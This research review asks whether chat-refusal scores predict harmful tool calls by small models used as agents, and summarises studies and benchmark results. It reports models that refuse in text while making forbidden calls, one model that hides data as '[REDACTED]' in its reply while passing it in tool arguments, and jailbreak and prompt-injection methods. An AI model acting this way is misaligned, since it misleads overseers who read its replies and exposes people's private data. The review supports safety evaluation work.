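# Do chat-refusal safety scores predict how small models behave as tool-using agents?

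## Chat-refusal scores, tool-using agents and small models

A chat-refusal score is the percentage of harmful requests that a language model declines when it can answer only in text. Developers publish these scores, and buyers use them to compare models. Many of the same models now also work as agents, using software tools to look up records, send email or move money for a user. An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful, so it is unclear how well its chat-refusal score predicts the harm it might do. This matters most for small models, which are cheap enough to run in large numbers and follow instructions less reliably than large ones.

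Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, give two examples of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, refusing a request in text while making the tool call anyway. In the first, the model had a set of simulated hospital tools, and a user asked it to "quietly" pull a patient's full record without filing an access request. The model wrote that it could not do this, cited privacy rules, and asked for a patient number so that it could use the tool properly. In the same turn, it called the record tool with a patient number the user had never supplied and with the option for protected health information switched on. In the second, the model wrote that it had only simulated a search of privileged legal files and would not carry it out, but the log for that turn contains the search, with privileged files included.

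Gemma, at 27 billion parameters, is not a small model, but small models also make tool calls while refusing in writing. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and found that 33.6% of the calls they made on harmful requests came with a written refusal. Models sometimes refuse only after they have acted. This happened in 29.5% of cases when the evaluation platform Arena tested 15 open-weight models, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026).

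### How a chat-refusal score is made

To produce a chat-refusal score, a test's designers collect harmful requests, a tester sends each one to the model and records one reply, and a judge marks each reply as a refusal or not. The score is the share of replies marked as refusals. It can change a good deal with the choice of requests or judge.

*SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue entry from the Stanford lab AIMS, describes an easy test of 100 blunt requests about self-harm, violence and illegal activity, with a classifier that marks each reply safe or unsafe. AIMS lists the test as saturated, meaning that models score near the top and the score no longer separates them well. The sample is also small, so a model that refuses 95 of the requests could have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is much harder, with 500 adversarial prompts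 written by experts, each with its own four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer. Scale AI, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, does the grading with a panel of language models.

The simplest judge is a program that looks for stock phrases. It works when refusals follow a formula, as they do in some models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical.

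A 72% share is high for free text, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, also relied on a fixed template. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so phrase-matching misses some refusals. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) checked their phrase-matcher against a language-model judge. The two agreed 97.1% of the time, and in 135 of the 140 disagreements the phrase-matcher had missed a safe reply. Gupta and colleagues used a model judge instead of phrase-matching and instructed it to count a full answer with disclaimers as compliance.

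HarmBench, a 2024 collection of harmful requests for automated attack testing, became one of the standard prompt sets. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models on HarmBench and four other tests. They complained that nobody measured safety in a comparable way, noting that as of March 2024, evaluators of the leading models were using only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018.

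Refusal rate alone is a flawed measure because a model that declines everything scores 100%. Test designers therefore add harmless requests and count how many the model refuses. AIMS's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that combines harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists five components: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and the firm's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with extra weight on refusals. Models that behave differently can therefore get the same score. If refusals carried two thirds of the weight, for example,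 a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80. A model that refused 75% and answered 90% would also score 80, although it complied with two and a half times as many harmful requests.

Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without a safety classifier, but tests proprietary models through their developers' services, where the developers' filters can affect the results. It restricts the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas where harm depends on context, such as data privacy. It also lists "malicious tool calls" as future scope. The hospital case above falls outside the index on both counts.

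### How a model calls a tool

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having four parts: a language model that plans, modules that take in information, modules that act, and a memory. The software around the model is called the harness. Gupta and colleagues used a very simple harness, with tools but no planning module or memory. In a typical harness, a call goes through four steps.

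1. The harness places a description of each tool in the model's context, next to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's request. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model generates its output piece by piece, as it does in chat. The output can be prose, a structured string that names a tool and fills in its arguments, or both in one turn.
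3. The harness looks for such a string. If it finds a well-formed one, it runs the named function with those arguments. In a safety test the function is usually a mock-up that returns invented data.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and lets the model continue, until the model stops calling tools or hits a limit. Cartagena and Teixeira set theirs at ten turns.

The third step does not depend on the prose. In chat, a refusal is the whole output, so the harmful content never appears, but an agent can output a refusal alongside a tool call, and the harness can show the user the refusal while it runs the call. Cartagena and Teixeira's harness worked this way, continuing its loop when a message contained both. Li and colleagues add that a filter can still catch a harmful sentence but cannot recall an email or a payment.

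The harness also affects what the model does. Cartagena and Teixeira added a short paragraph to the system prompt, telling the model to check authorization before any call. For GPT-5.2, a large hosted model, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%. An agent score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a buyer who changes the system prompt is no longer using the system that was tested.

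### How testers score an agent

Many tests apply fixed rules to the tool call itself. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 such rules, one per tool, as short programs that take the tool's name and arguments and return true or false. Some rules fire when the call turns on an option for protected data, as in the hospital case. Others fire when an approval field is empty or contains something like "skip_approval", and others when the arguments contain words such as "evade". These rules always give the same result for the same call and don't need a second model.

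Gupta and colleagues' rules fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model, and Cartagena and Teixeira's on 3.8%. For DeepSeek V3.2, another large model, the figure was 14.2%. In one of those runs, the user asked for a single logging setting. The model fetched it, then requested the entire configuration, which triggered the rule against exposing secrets. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a false positive because they saw no intent to leak anything, though a system administrator might well disagree. They also concede that rules that inspect one call at a time can miss a series of harmless-looking calls that add up to a harmful result.

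Such rules score the attempt. Cartagena and Teixeira mark a forbidden call as unsafe even when an enforcement layer then blocks it, and Gupta and colleagues never ran the calls at all. Testers can instead inspect the environment afterwards. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) is one study that relies on this method for ordinary competence:

 it uses BFCL v3, a benchmark of harmless multi-turn tasks that checks whether the agent left the connected services in the correct final state. The same check works for harm: the file is gone or it is still there. It catches damage by a route that no rule foresaw, but it also passes an agent that tried to do harm and bungled it, which is a real worry with small models. A matched harmless task helps here. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, has such pairs, and in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* they serve to measure harm and over-refusal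 together.

When the harm lies in the content of an answer, testers resort to using a model as judge. Nawal and colleagues gave their models a tool that only fetched web pages, so the call itself did no harm. GPT-4o rated each final answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. It agreed with a human on 86% of 400 sampled outputs, so this method is more open to error than a rule that checks a call's arguments. But it caught harmful answers that counting tool calls would have missed. Mistral 7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly using information from its training.

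### What counts as a small model

"Small" has no fixed meaning in this field. Here it covers open-weight models of up to about 14 billion parameters and lightweight hosted models of undisclosed size, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven of Nawal and colleagues' open-weight models qualify. Of the five that Gupta and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B, Command R 7B and Qwen3 14B qualify, but Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B are too large.

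The size limit is a convention, and some models fall on either side of it depending on how size is measured. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, so it needs a lot of storage but little computation. By total size it falls outside the definition. Its model card, which appears in Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B NVFP4*, still shows why developers want light models as agents. It recommends the model for long-running autonomous work, as a "sub-agent workhorse", and for personal hardware. A sub-agent takes narrow jobs from a larger system, often many at once, so the cost of each call soon matters. A model of 14 billion parameters takes up about 7 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to four bits, which fits on a good laptop. A model running on a laptop has no provider's filter, so the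 person who installed it is responsible for any safeguards between its output and the user's files.

### Three senses of "predict"

A chat-refusal score could predict how an agent responds to each request, how safe it is relative to other agents, or how often it behaves safely overall. A score that predicts one of these may not predict the others.

Prediction request by request means that if a model refuses a given request in chat, it makes no unsafe call when it receives the same request with tools. Gupta and colleagues measure the failures as conditioned divergence:

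$$\text{conditioned divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

The measure compares two separate runs, one without tools and one with them. A value of zero would mean that every refusal in the first run carried over to the second. The hospital case differs slightly because the refusal and the tool call came in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira's GAP metric counts cases like this.

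Someone choosing between models may need only prediction by rank: the model that refuses more in chat should also be the safer agent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, frames its test this way, as whether one score can stand in for another when ranking models. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ models and no ties, and with $d$ as the difference between a model's places in the two rankings,

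$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation equals +1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Small score changes can reorder models when their chat scores are close together near the top, as they were for the eight models in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), whose refusal rates with tools were far apart. The choice of chat test also matters, because Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that refusal strictness was only one of three factors behind eight safety benchmarks.

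Prediction by level is the most demanding sense and probably the one a casual reader assumes. It means that a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests in chat should act harmfully on about 5% of them as an agent. In Gupta and colleagues' data, this method overestimates harm for some models and underestimates it for others. Command R 7B refused 67% of harmful requests in chat, which would suggest unsafe calls on about 33%, but it made them on 11%. Qwen3 14B refused 75%, which would suggest about 25%, but it made unsafe calls on 54%.

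A chat-refusal score can match the level of unsafe behavior with tools and still miss failures on individual requests. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in chat and makes unsafe calls on 10 of the same 100 with tools. The level is exactly right, but if all ten unsafe calls are on requests the model refused in chat, its conditioned divergence is 11% (10 of 90), and the chat test predicted none of them. Chat scores can also rank models correctly but get the level wrong. If three models refuse 95%, 90% and 85% of harmful requests in chat and make unsafe calls on 50%, 55% and 60% with tools, their order is correct, but a buyer who picked the first would still have an agent that makes unsafe calls on half of harmful requests.

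## The same request put in chat and with tools

The most direct test of whether a chat refusal carries over to tool use is to give a model the same request with and without tools. Researchers began publishing such comparisons in 2024, and the early ones used models that developers have since replaced.

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. They wrote some of the tasks and took others from chat collections, including HarmBench. The models refused harmful instructions as chatbots but not as browser agents. After people reworded the requests, agents running on two large models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, pursued 98 and 63 of the tasks respectively. These counts reflect both the browser and the rewording, so they do not show the effect of the browser alone.

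*AgentHarm* also dates from 2024 (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, published 2025). It has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, from fraud to harassment, which become 440 when details are left out or hints added. Each task requires two to eight different tools. In one, the user asks the agent to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and to order one. A short program checks whether the agent called the search, web-page and email tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit, and its harm score is its average credit over all tasks, from 0 to 1.

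Small models varied widely. GPT-4o mini, a lightweight hosted model, refused 22% of the tasks and had a harm score of 0.63. Claude 3 Haiku, also lightweight, refused 84% and scored 0.11. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% and scored 0.03, although it also struggled to write valid tool calls. Mistral Large 2, a larger model, refused about 1% and scored 0.82.

To compare agent tasks with chat, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks so that each needed only a single written answer. GPT-4o refused 73% of these chat requests but only 50% of the agent tasks. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each refused about seven points more in chat. These percentages all fit a sample of 44 requests, fewer than the 76 tasks the paper mentions, so a seven-point gap would be three requests. When the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get around refusals, Claude 3 Haiku, the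 only small model of the four, refused more often as an agent (91%) than in chat (73%).

### One request in three versions

Gupta and colleagues tested the same requests in chat and with tools on five models, three of them small. Their 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmful. Each harmful request comes in three versions: a plain chat prompt, a prompt to a model with five tools for that domain, and a second tool prompt that adds jailbreak-style pressure. This gives 384 matched triples for each model. The requests vary in phrasing, from blunt instructions to roleplay, and the system prompt is neutral, stresses safety or encourages tool use.

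Claude Opus 5 judged whether each chat reply was a refusal. A second judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 97.4% of 538 examples. The tool calls were judged using the 20 fixed rules, without a model.

Gupta and colleagues calculated conditioned divergence separately for the plain and the pressured tool prompts. The measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model that complies with everything in chat cannot appear to lose refusals with tools.

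| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, plain tool prompt | Conditioned divergence, plain | Conditioned divergence, pressured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Each divergence figure has a 95% confidence interval of at most ±9 points, so Qwen's lead is not due to chance, but the order of Gemma and Command R easily could be.

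Qwen3 14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289 once it had tools. Command R 7B refused 256 in chat and made an unsafe call on about 25 of those. Qwen therefore had a slightly better chat score, but with tools it made unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat about five times as often as Command R did. Command R's low figure is partly due to how rarely it called any tool, even for harmless requests, so it may not reflect better judgment.

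Chat refusals still gave some indication of which requests a model would handle safely with tools. The rates in the table imply that, on requests they had *not* refused in chat, the models made unsafe calls about 62% of the time for Qwen, 48% for Llama, 41% for Mistral, 24% for Gemma and 14% for Command R. Each figure is higher than that model's divergence. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat (23%) as on one it had not (48%). The differences for Qwen (52% against 62%) and Command R are small enough to be due to chance. Llama's chat results would therefore help a tester predict which requests it would mishandle as an agent, but Qwen's would help very little.

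Most of the divergence appeared even when requests were in ordinary language, without any pressure. Pressured prompts raised it by 14 points for Qwen and 6 for Mistral, left it unchanged for Llama and Command R, and slightly lowered it for Gemma.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that divergence does not track model size, noting that Llama is five times as large as Qwen but diverged less than half as often. However, Llama's result is the least reliable in the table. When they measured unsafe calls again, as baselines for experiments on the models' internal activations, Llama's rate was 45%, 52% or 61% instead of 29%. The other four models stayed within nine points of their figures in the table. If the higher rates are right, Llama acted unsafely about as often as Qwen did. In any case, the five models come from five developers and differ in much more than size.

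### What the system prompt changes

A system prompt with safety reminders lowered conditioned divergence for all five models, but by very different amounts. Compared with the neutral prompt, divergence fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama. Among the small models, it fell from 63% to 39% for Qwen, from 8% to 4% for Command R, and only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. The prompt that encouraged tool use roughly doubled divergence for Mistral, to 49%, and for Command R, to 18%, but did not raise it for the other three models.

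These comparisons are less exact than they appear, because the chat version of each triple keeps the same system prompt. Safety reminders can change which requests a model refuses in chat, so the 3% and the 25% for Gemma may refer to different sets of requests. The direction agrees with an earlier AgentHarm result. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse anything malicious or illegal, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 49% to 83% and its harm score fell from 0.48 to 0.17.

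Even with the safety prompt in place, Qwen made an unsafe call on about two in five of the requests it had refused in chat, and Mistral did so on nearly one in four.

### Refusing and calling in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira used a narrower measure, how often a refusal and a forbidden tool call occur in the same run. In February 2026, they tested six frontier models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of their 17,420 runs, 13,533 contained a harmful request and 3,887 a harmless control. Most of the harmful requests used a jailbreak, such as an invented emergency or a user posing as the head of a drug regulator.

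Each harmful run has one of four outcomes:

- **Safe:** the model attempts no forbidden call.
- **GAP:** it attempts a forbidden call, but its final message is a refusal and contains no personal data.
- **LEAK:** it attempts a forbidden call, and personal data appears in its final message.
- **Other unsafe:** it attempts a forbidden call and neither refuses nor reveals personal data.

GPT-5.2 had the most GAP cases. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, the model refused in text in 266 runs and also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models.

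With a system prompt that told the models to check authorization first, 219 GAP cases remained, about 5% of the harmful runs under that prompt. They occurred in all six models. Legal requests accounted for 108 of the 219. These requests mention privilege and confidentiality, and such words tended to produce a refusal in the text without stopping the tool call.

A model that made a forbidden call usually went on to hand over the data, and contradictions of this kind were a less common failure. Under the neutral system prompt, GAP cases made up 21% of harmful runs for GPT-5.2 and 2% to 8% for the other models. LEAK cases made up 42% to 57% for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 11%.

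GAP and conditioned divergence can classify the same behavior differently. If a model refuses a request in chat but, once it has tools, fetches the records and passes them on without objection, conditioned divergence counts this as a failure of transfer. GAP does not count it, because the tool run contains no refusal, so even a model that never refuses can have a GAP rate of zero. If the model instead complies in chat and, with tools, writes a refusal while making the forbidden call, GAP counts the run and conditioned divergence excludes the request. GPT-5.2's 79% and Qwen's 52% are therefore shares of different things and can't be used to rank the two models.

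Only conditioned divergence tests whether a chat-refusal score predicts behavior with tools. The earlier study's method includes no chat runs, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as having also posed each request in plain chat, so it cannot show what its six models would have refused without tools. Its result matters more for monitoring, because anyone who monitored an agent by reading its replies would have taken GPT-5.2's 211 refusals as a sign that nothing had happened.

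In one logged run, the user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play an "evil confidant" who ignores access controls. In its reasoning, the model identified this as a jailbreak and rejected the role. It then concluded that the tools had their own access controls, which could check whether the user had permission, and requested four production secrets, including a database password. An enforcement layer blocked the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the full values, such as social security numbers, in its tool-call arguments.

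Cartagena and Teixeira sorted the unsafe runs by keyword and put 222 of Claude's 254 in the same category as the "evil confidant" case. The sorting is rough because nobody checked it against human labels. They attribute the split between text and tool calls to safety training, which they say mostly rewards good text and leaves the choice of tool calls partly untouched. Experiments on models' activations can test this explanation.

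### Plain models and their search agents

A third group of studies compares a model on its own with a search agent built on the same model. These studies score the written answer instead of the tool calls, so they show whether the model still refuses when it runs as an agent, but not whether the agent takes a harmful action.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, ran this comparison mainly on small models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and the hosted GPT-4o mini. On 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, the models refused 95–98% without tools, but only 68% (Qwen) to 86% (Llama) when they could search Wikipedia. On 250 harmful tasks from SafeArena, a benchmark for the misuse of web agents, refusals fell from 75–90% to 57–68%.

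They also repeated the Wikipedia test on four sizes of Gemma 3, which allows a comparison by size within one model family. The figures below are refusal rates.

| Gemma 3 | XSTest, plain | XSTest, with Wikipedia | SafeArena, plain | SafeArena, with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 99% | 68% | 82% | 24% |
| 4B | 99% | 78% | 90% | 59% |
| 12B | 99% | 87% | 92% | 57% |
| 27B | 100% | 94% | 91% | 70% |

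In chat, XSTest scores do not separate the 1B model from the 27B one, but with Wikipedia the two are 26 points apart. On SafeArena, the smallest model lost 58 points and the largest lost 21. This is the best evidence from these comparisons that chat scores overstate the safety of small models more than that of large ones, though it comes from one model family and one kind of agent. The judge was Prometheus, a 7B model whose refusal ratings agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

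The number and relevance of the documents an agent retrieved had little effect on how often it refused. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, an agent that fetched a single document refused much less than the plain model. Letting it search four times and fetch ten documents each time lowered refusals only a little further. A better search method, which found the relevant documents 50% of the time instead of 17%, did not bring refusals back up. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to retrieve and answer push a model toward completing the task and away from evaluating whether it should.

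Prompts telling the agent to consider ethics before searching and to check its answer afterwards restored some of the lost refusals. The plain Gemma 3 4B refused 88% of the SafeArena tasks. One web agent built on it refused 57% without these prompts and 78% with them.

The study also reports fewer refusals on two tests of social bias, but these results are weaker evidence of harm. Yu and colleagues shortened one set of questions to make them searchable, asking, for example, whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A model that looks up employment statistics to answer this has not obviously done anything wrong.

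*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison with deep-research agents, which run a long series of searches and write a report. Its benchmark includes 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 fields, including chemistry, medicine and law. OpenAI's o3-mini, a lightweight hosted model, refused 73% of the hazardous questions on its own, but 34% inside DeerFlow and 42% inside WebThinker, two open-source research frameworks. Among larger models, o3 refused 82% on its own and 45% as OpenAI's Deep Research agent. DeepSeek-R1 refused 54% on its own, 26% in DeerFlow and 12% in WebThinker.

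The agents also refused fewer harmless questions. o3-mini wrongly refused 35% of them on its own and none in either framework, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 55% to none. For at least these two models, the frameworks seem to have reduced refusals in general, not just refusals of hazardous questions. SciHazard also rates how dangerous the answers are, based on their practical detail and how hard the information is to find elsewhere. When o3-mini answered, its answers were slightly less dangerous inside the frameworks, but its overall danger rating still about doubled because it answered many more questions.

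Not every pair followed this pattern. Gemini Deep Research refused slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (63% versus 58%), but its answers were more dangerous. Qwen3.5 35B, which is too large to count as a small model, refused somewhat less often in both frameworks. In DeerFlow it also refused 88% of the harmless questions, and Li and colleagues warn against treating its low danger rating there as evidence of safety.

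### What changes besides the tools

An ideal experiment would add tools and change nothing else. None of these studies quite does that, and the most obvious other change is the wording of the request. In the triples used by Gupta and colleagues, the chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts name particular ones and ask the model to use them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the divergence to the tools alone. AgentHarm's chat requests are rewritten tasks, and research frameworks such as DeerFlow add their own instructions around the question. To separate the effect of wording from that of tools, a tester would have to give a model both wordings with tools and both without.

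Cartagena and Teixeira wrote each request in two forms, one that named the tool and one that described only the goal. For five of the six models, the wording did not significantly change how often the model attempted a forbidden call. For GPT-5.2, naming the tool cut the share of safe runs by ten points. If small models respond similarly, wording accounts for some of the divergence but not most of it. Nobody has shown that they do, and a model that follows instructions less reliably could be more or less sensitive to wording.

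Many of Gupta and colleagues' requests ask for an action, such as pulling a student's academic history and sending it to a private address. In chat, a model without tools cannot do this even if it is willing. Llama's entire reply was "I can't fulfill that request," which could mean either that it objected or that it lacked the tools, and the judge counts it as a refusal either way. Some chat refusals may therefore have been statements of inability, which would disappear once the model had the tools. This would inflate conditioned divergence without any failure of safety training. Requests for harmful text, as in XSTest, avoid this problem because they require no tools, and refusals of those requests also fell when the model became an agent.

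Gupta and colleagues also ran each prompt only once per model. A model might refuse a borderline request in one run and comply with the same request in the next, and conditioned divergence would count that as an effect of the tools. Running the chat prompts a second time would show how often this happens. Such variation could plausibly explain much of Command R's 10%, but is unlikely to explain much of Qwen's 52%.

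AgentHarm and the two studies of forbidden calls used simulated tools. Cartagena and Teixeira's simulated tools return all their data to any caller, without a login or permission check. A real hospital system would reject many of these calls, so the rates measure how often a model attempts them, not how often it would succeed. In one of their three test modes, the software blocked forbidden calls, and the models attempted them about as often as they did without blocking. This is weak evidence on whether obstacles deter a model, because the first sign of the block was a failed forbidden call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe.

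An agent may also make a forbidden call before deciding whether to comply. For example, it might open a file to see what it contains, find patient records and then decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira score that run as GAP, the same as a run in which the model refuses but exports the data anyway. They argue that exploration is unlikely to explain most of the 219 cases under the safety prompt, since 167 of them contain only one forbidden call. This argument is weak because an agent that was exploring would also make one call and then refuse. Their stronger point is that the query has already reached the database, and in many workplaces opening the record is itself the violation.

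This objection applies less to Gupta and colleagues' rules. Many of them trigger only when a call's arguments are improper, and a model that was only inspecting data would not need to fake an approval. The calls also never ran, so the model could not have seen any data and then declined to continue.

Only four small models have been scored on both their refusals of matched chat requests and their tool calls: Claude 3 Haiku in AgentHarm, and Mistral 7B, Command R 7B and Qwen3 14B in Gupta and colleagues' triples. Gupta and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, which matters for Qwen because it can reason at length before it answers. Yu and colleagues cover more small models and SciHazard adds o3-mini, but both studies judge only what the models write. None of these small models came out in 2026.

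## Do chat scores rank models as agent tests do?

A chat score that overstates every model's safety can still help a buyer choose if it ranks the models correctly. Gupta and colleagues tested five models with matched requests, which allows a first check of the ranking. The rank correlation below was calculated for this report from their rates, because they did not publish one. In both rankings, 1 is the safest model, and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

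| Model | Refused in chat | Rank in chat | Unsafe calls, plain tool prompt | Rank with tools | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 1 | 28.9% | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 2 | 54.4% | 5 | 9 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 3 | 11.2% | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 4 | 17.2% | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 5 | 35.4% | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 22, which gives

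$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 22}{5 \times 24} = -0.10.$$

With a value this close to zero, the order in chat would not have helped a buyer guess the order with tools. Qwen came second in chat and last with tools. (Correlating chat refusal with the unsafe-call rate itself, where a high number is bad, gives the same result with the sign reversed, +0.10.)

Five models are too few to settle the matter, though. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction would still occur by chance 45% of the time (in 54 of the 120 possible orderings). A rough 95% interval around −0.10 runs from −0.90 to +0.86. Small changes in the data also shift the correlation. Llama and Qwen were less than one point apart in chat, and swapping them would change it to −0.30. Using the 61% that Gupta and colleagues found for Llama's unsafe calls in another measurement would change it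 to −0.60.

### The best evidence that chat tests predict something

The July 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* tested a larger panel of up to 22 models from nine developers on four benchmarks, using the benchmarks' official code. About half the models were small, and all were released in 2024 or 2025.

- **AgentHarm** has 44 tasks in this version. The audit's safety score is one minus the harm score.
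- **InjecAgent** tests prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in material the agent reads tries to redirect it. The auditors used 300 cases.
- **AgentDojo** also tests prompt injection, here in a simulated Slack workspace. Only five models have results.
- **R-Judge** has the model read 571 stored records of agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. The model takes no action itself.

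None of these is a chat-refusal test, so the auditors added one. They took 50 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, a collection for testing jailbreaks, and gave each to the models as plain text, using three published jailbreak templates. One uses role-play, another requires the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, and the third forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

Across 19 models, safety on this chat test had a correlation of +0.72 with safety on AgentHarm. This is the strongest evidence so far that a chat test can rank models as an agent test does. The 95% interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97. To calculate it, the auditors resampled the eight developers rather than individual models, because models from the same developer tend to be similar.

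The +0.72 is adjusted for general knowledge, since greater capability alone might raise a model's scores on both tests. The auditors measured knowledge by averaging results on two question sets, MMLU and GPQA. They then removed from each safety ranking whatever the knowledge ranking could predict, and correlated what was left. The paper does not give the unadjusted correlation, but it is probably close because there was little to remove. Knowledge correlated only +0.08 with the chat test, and the GPQA and AgentHarm scores in the audit's main table correlate at about +0.1.

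Both tests measure compliance with plainly harmful requests, so some agreement is to be expected, and the auditors do not take it as evidence of general safety. The agreement still matters to a buyer, because it suggests that a model that complies with harmful requests in chat more readily than its rivals will also carry out more harmful tasks as an agent.

Both tests use graders from OpenAI, which might explain why they agree. But a Gemini grader scored the chat test almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), and when the auditors replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini, the +0.72 correlation between the tests fell only to +0.67. The tests might also agree because both favor models that refuse everything. AgentHarm safety was unrelated to over-refusal on XSTest's harmless questions (a correlation of −0.01 across 17 models), which is evidence against this explanation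 but doesn't rule it out.

Missing results are a more serious problem. Command R and Qwen 2.5 7B have chat scores but no usable AgentHarm run. If both had scored 0.90 for safety on AgentHarm, the correlation would drop to +0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.90. Small models are the most likely to lack usable agent results because many have trouble with tools.

The chat test was also much harder than those behind most published refusal scores. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, which use no jailbreak, every model refused between 83% and 100%, and the correlation with AgentHarm was only +0.24. With the role-play template alone, half of the models refused every request, and the correlation was +0.50. It reached +0.72 when the auditors averaged three templates and no model had a perfect score. Ordinary chat tests may therefore predict poorly in part because they are too easy to reveal differences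 between models. The evidence is thin, since with about 18 models the audit could reliably detect only correlations of 0.62 or more. The true correlation for XSTest could be moderate despite the measured +0.24.

The audit and the matched experiments are compatible. The correlation measures how the models rank, not how often each one fails. The harms also differ. AgentHarm's tasks are mostly obvious wrongs such as fraud and harassment, whereas many requests in the matched triples are ordinary office actions, like opening a record, that become harmful because the user lacks authorization. A model can refuse the first kind reliably and still carry out the second. The correlation of +0.72 is also well inside the interval for the five-model calculation above.

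### Agent tests disagree with one another

The same chat test did not predict scores on the other two benchmarks. After the same adjustment, its correlation was +0.21 with InjecAgent and −0.11 with R-Judge, neither distinguishable from zero. The three agent tests rank the models differently, so no chat score could have matched all of them. The table gives the audit's scores for the nine small models that completed all three tests. Higher scores are safer, and R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless records that the model labels as safe.

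| Small model | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent robustness | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Nova Lite | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
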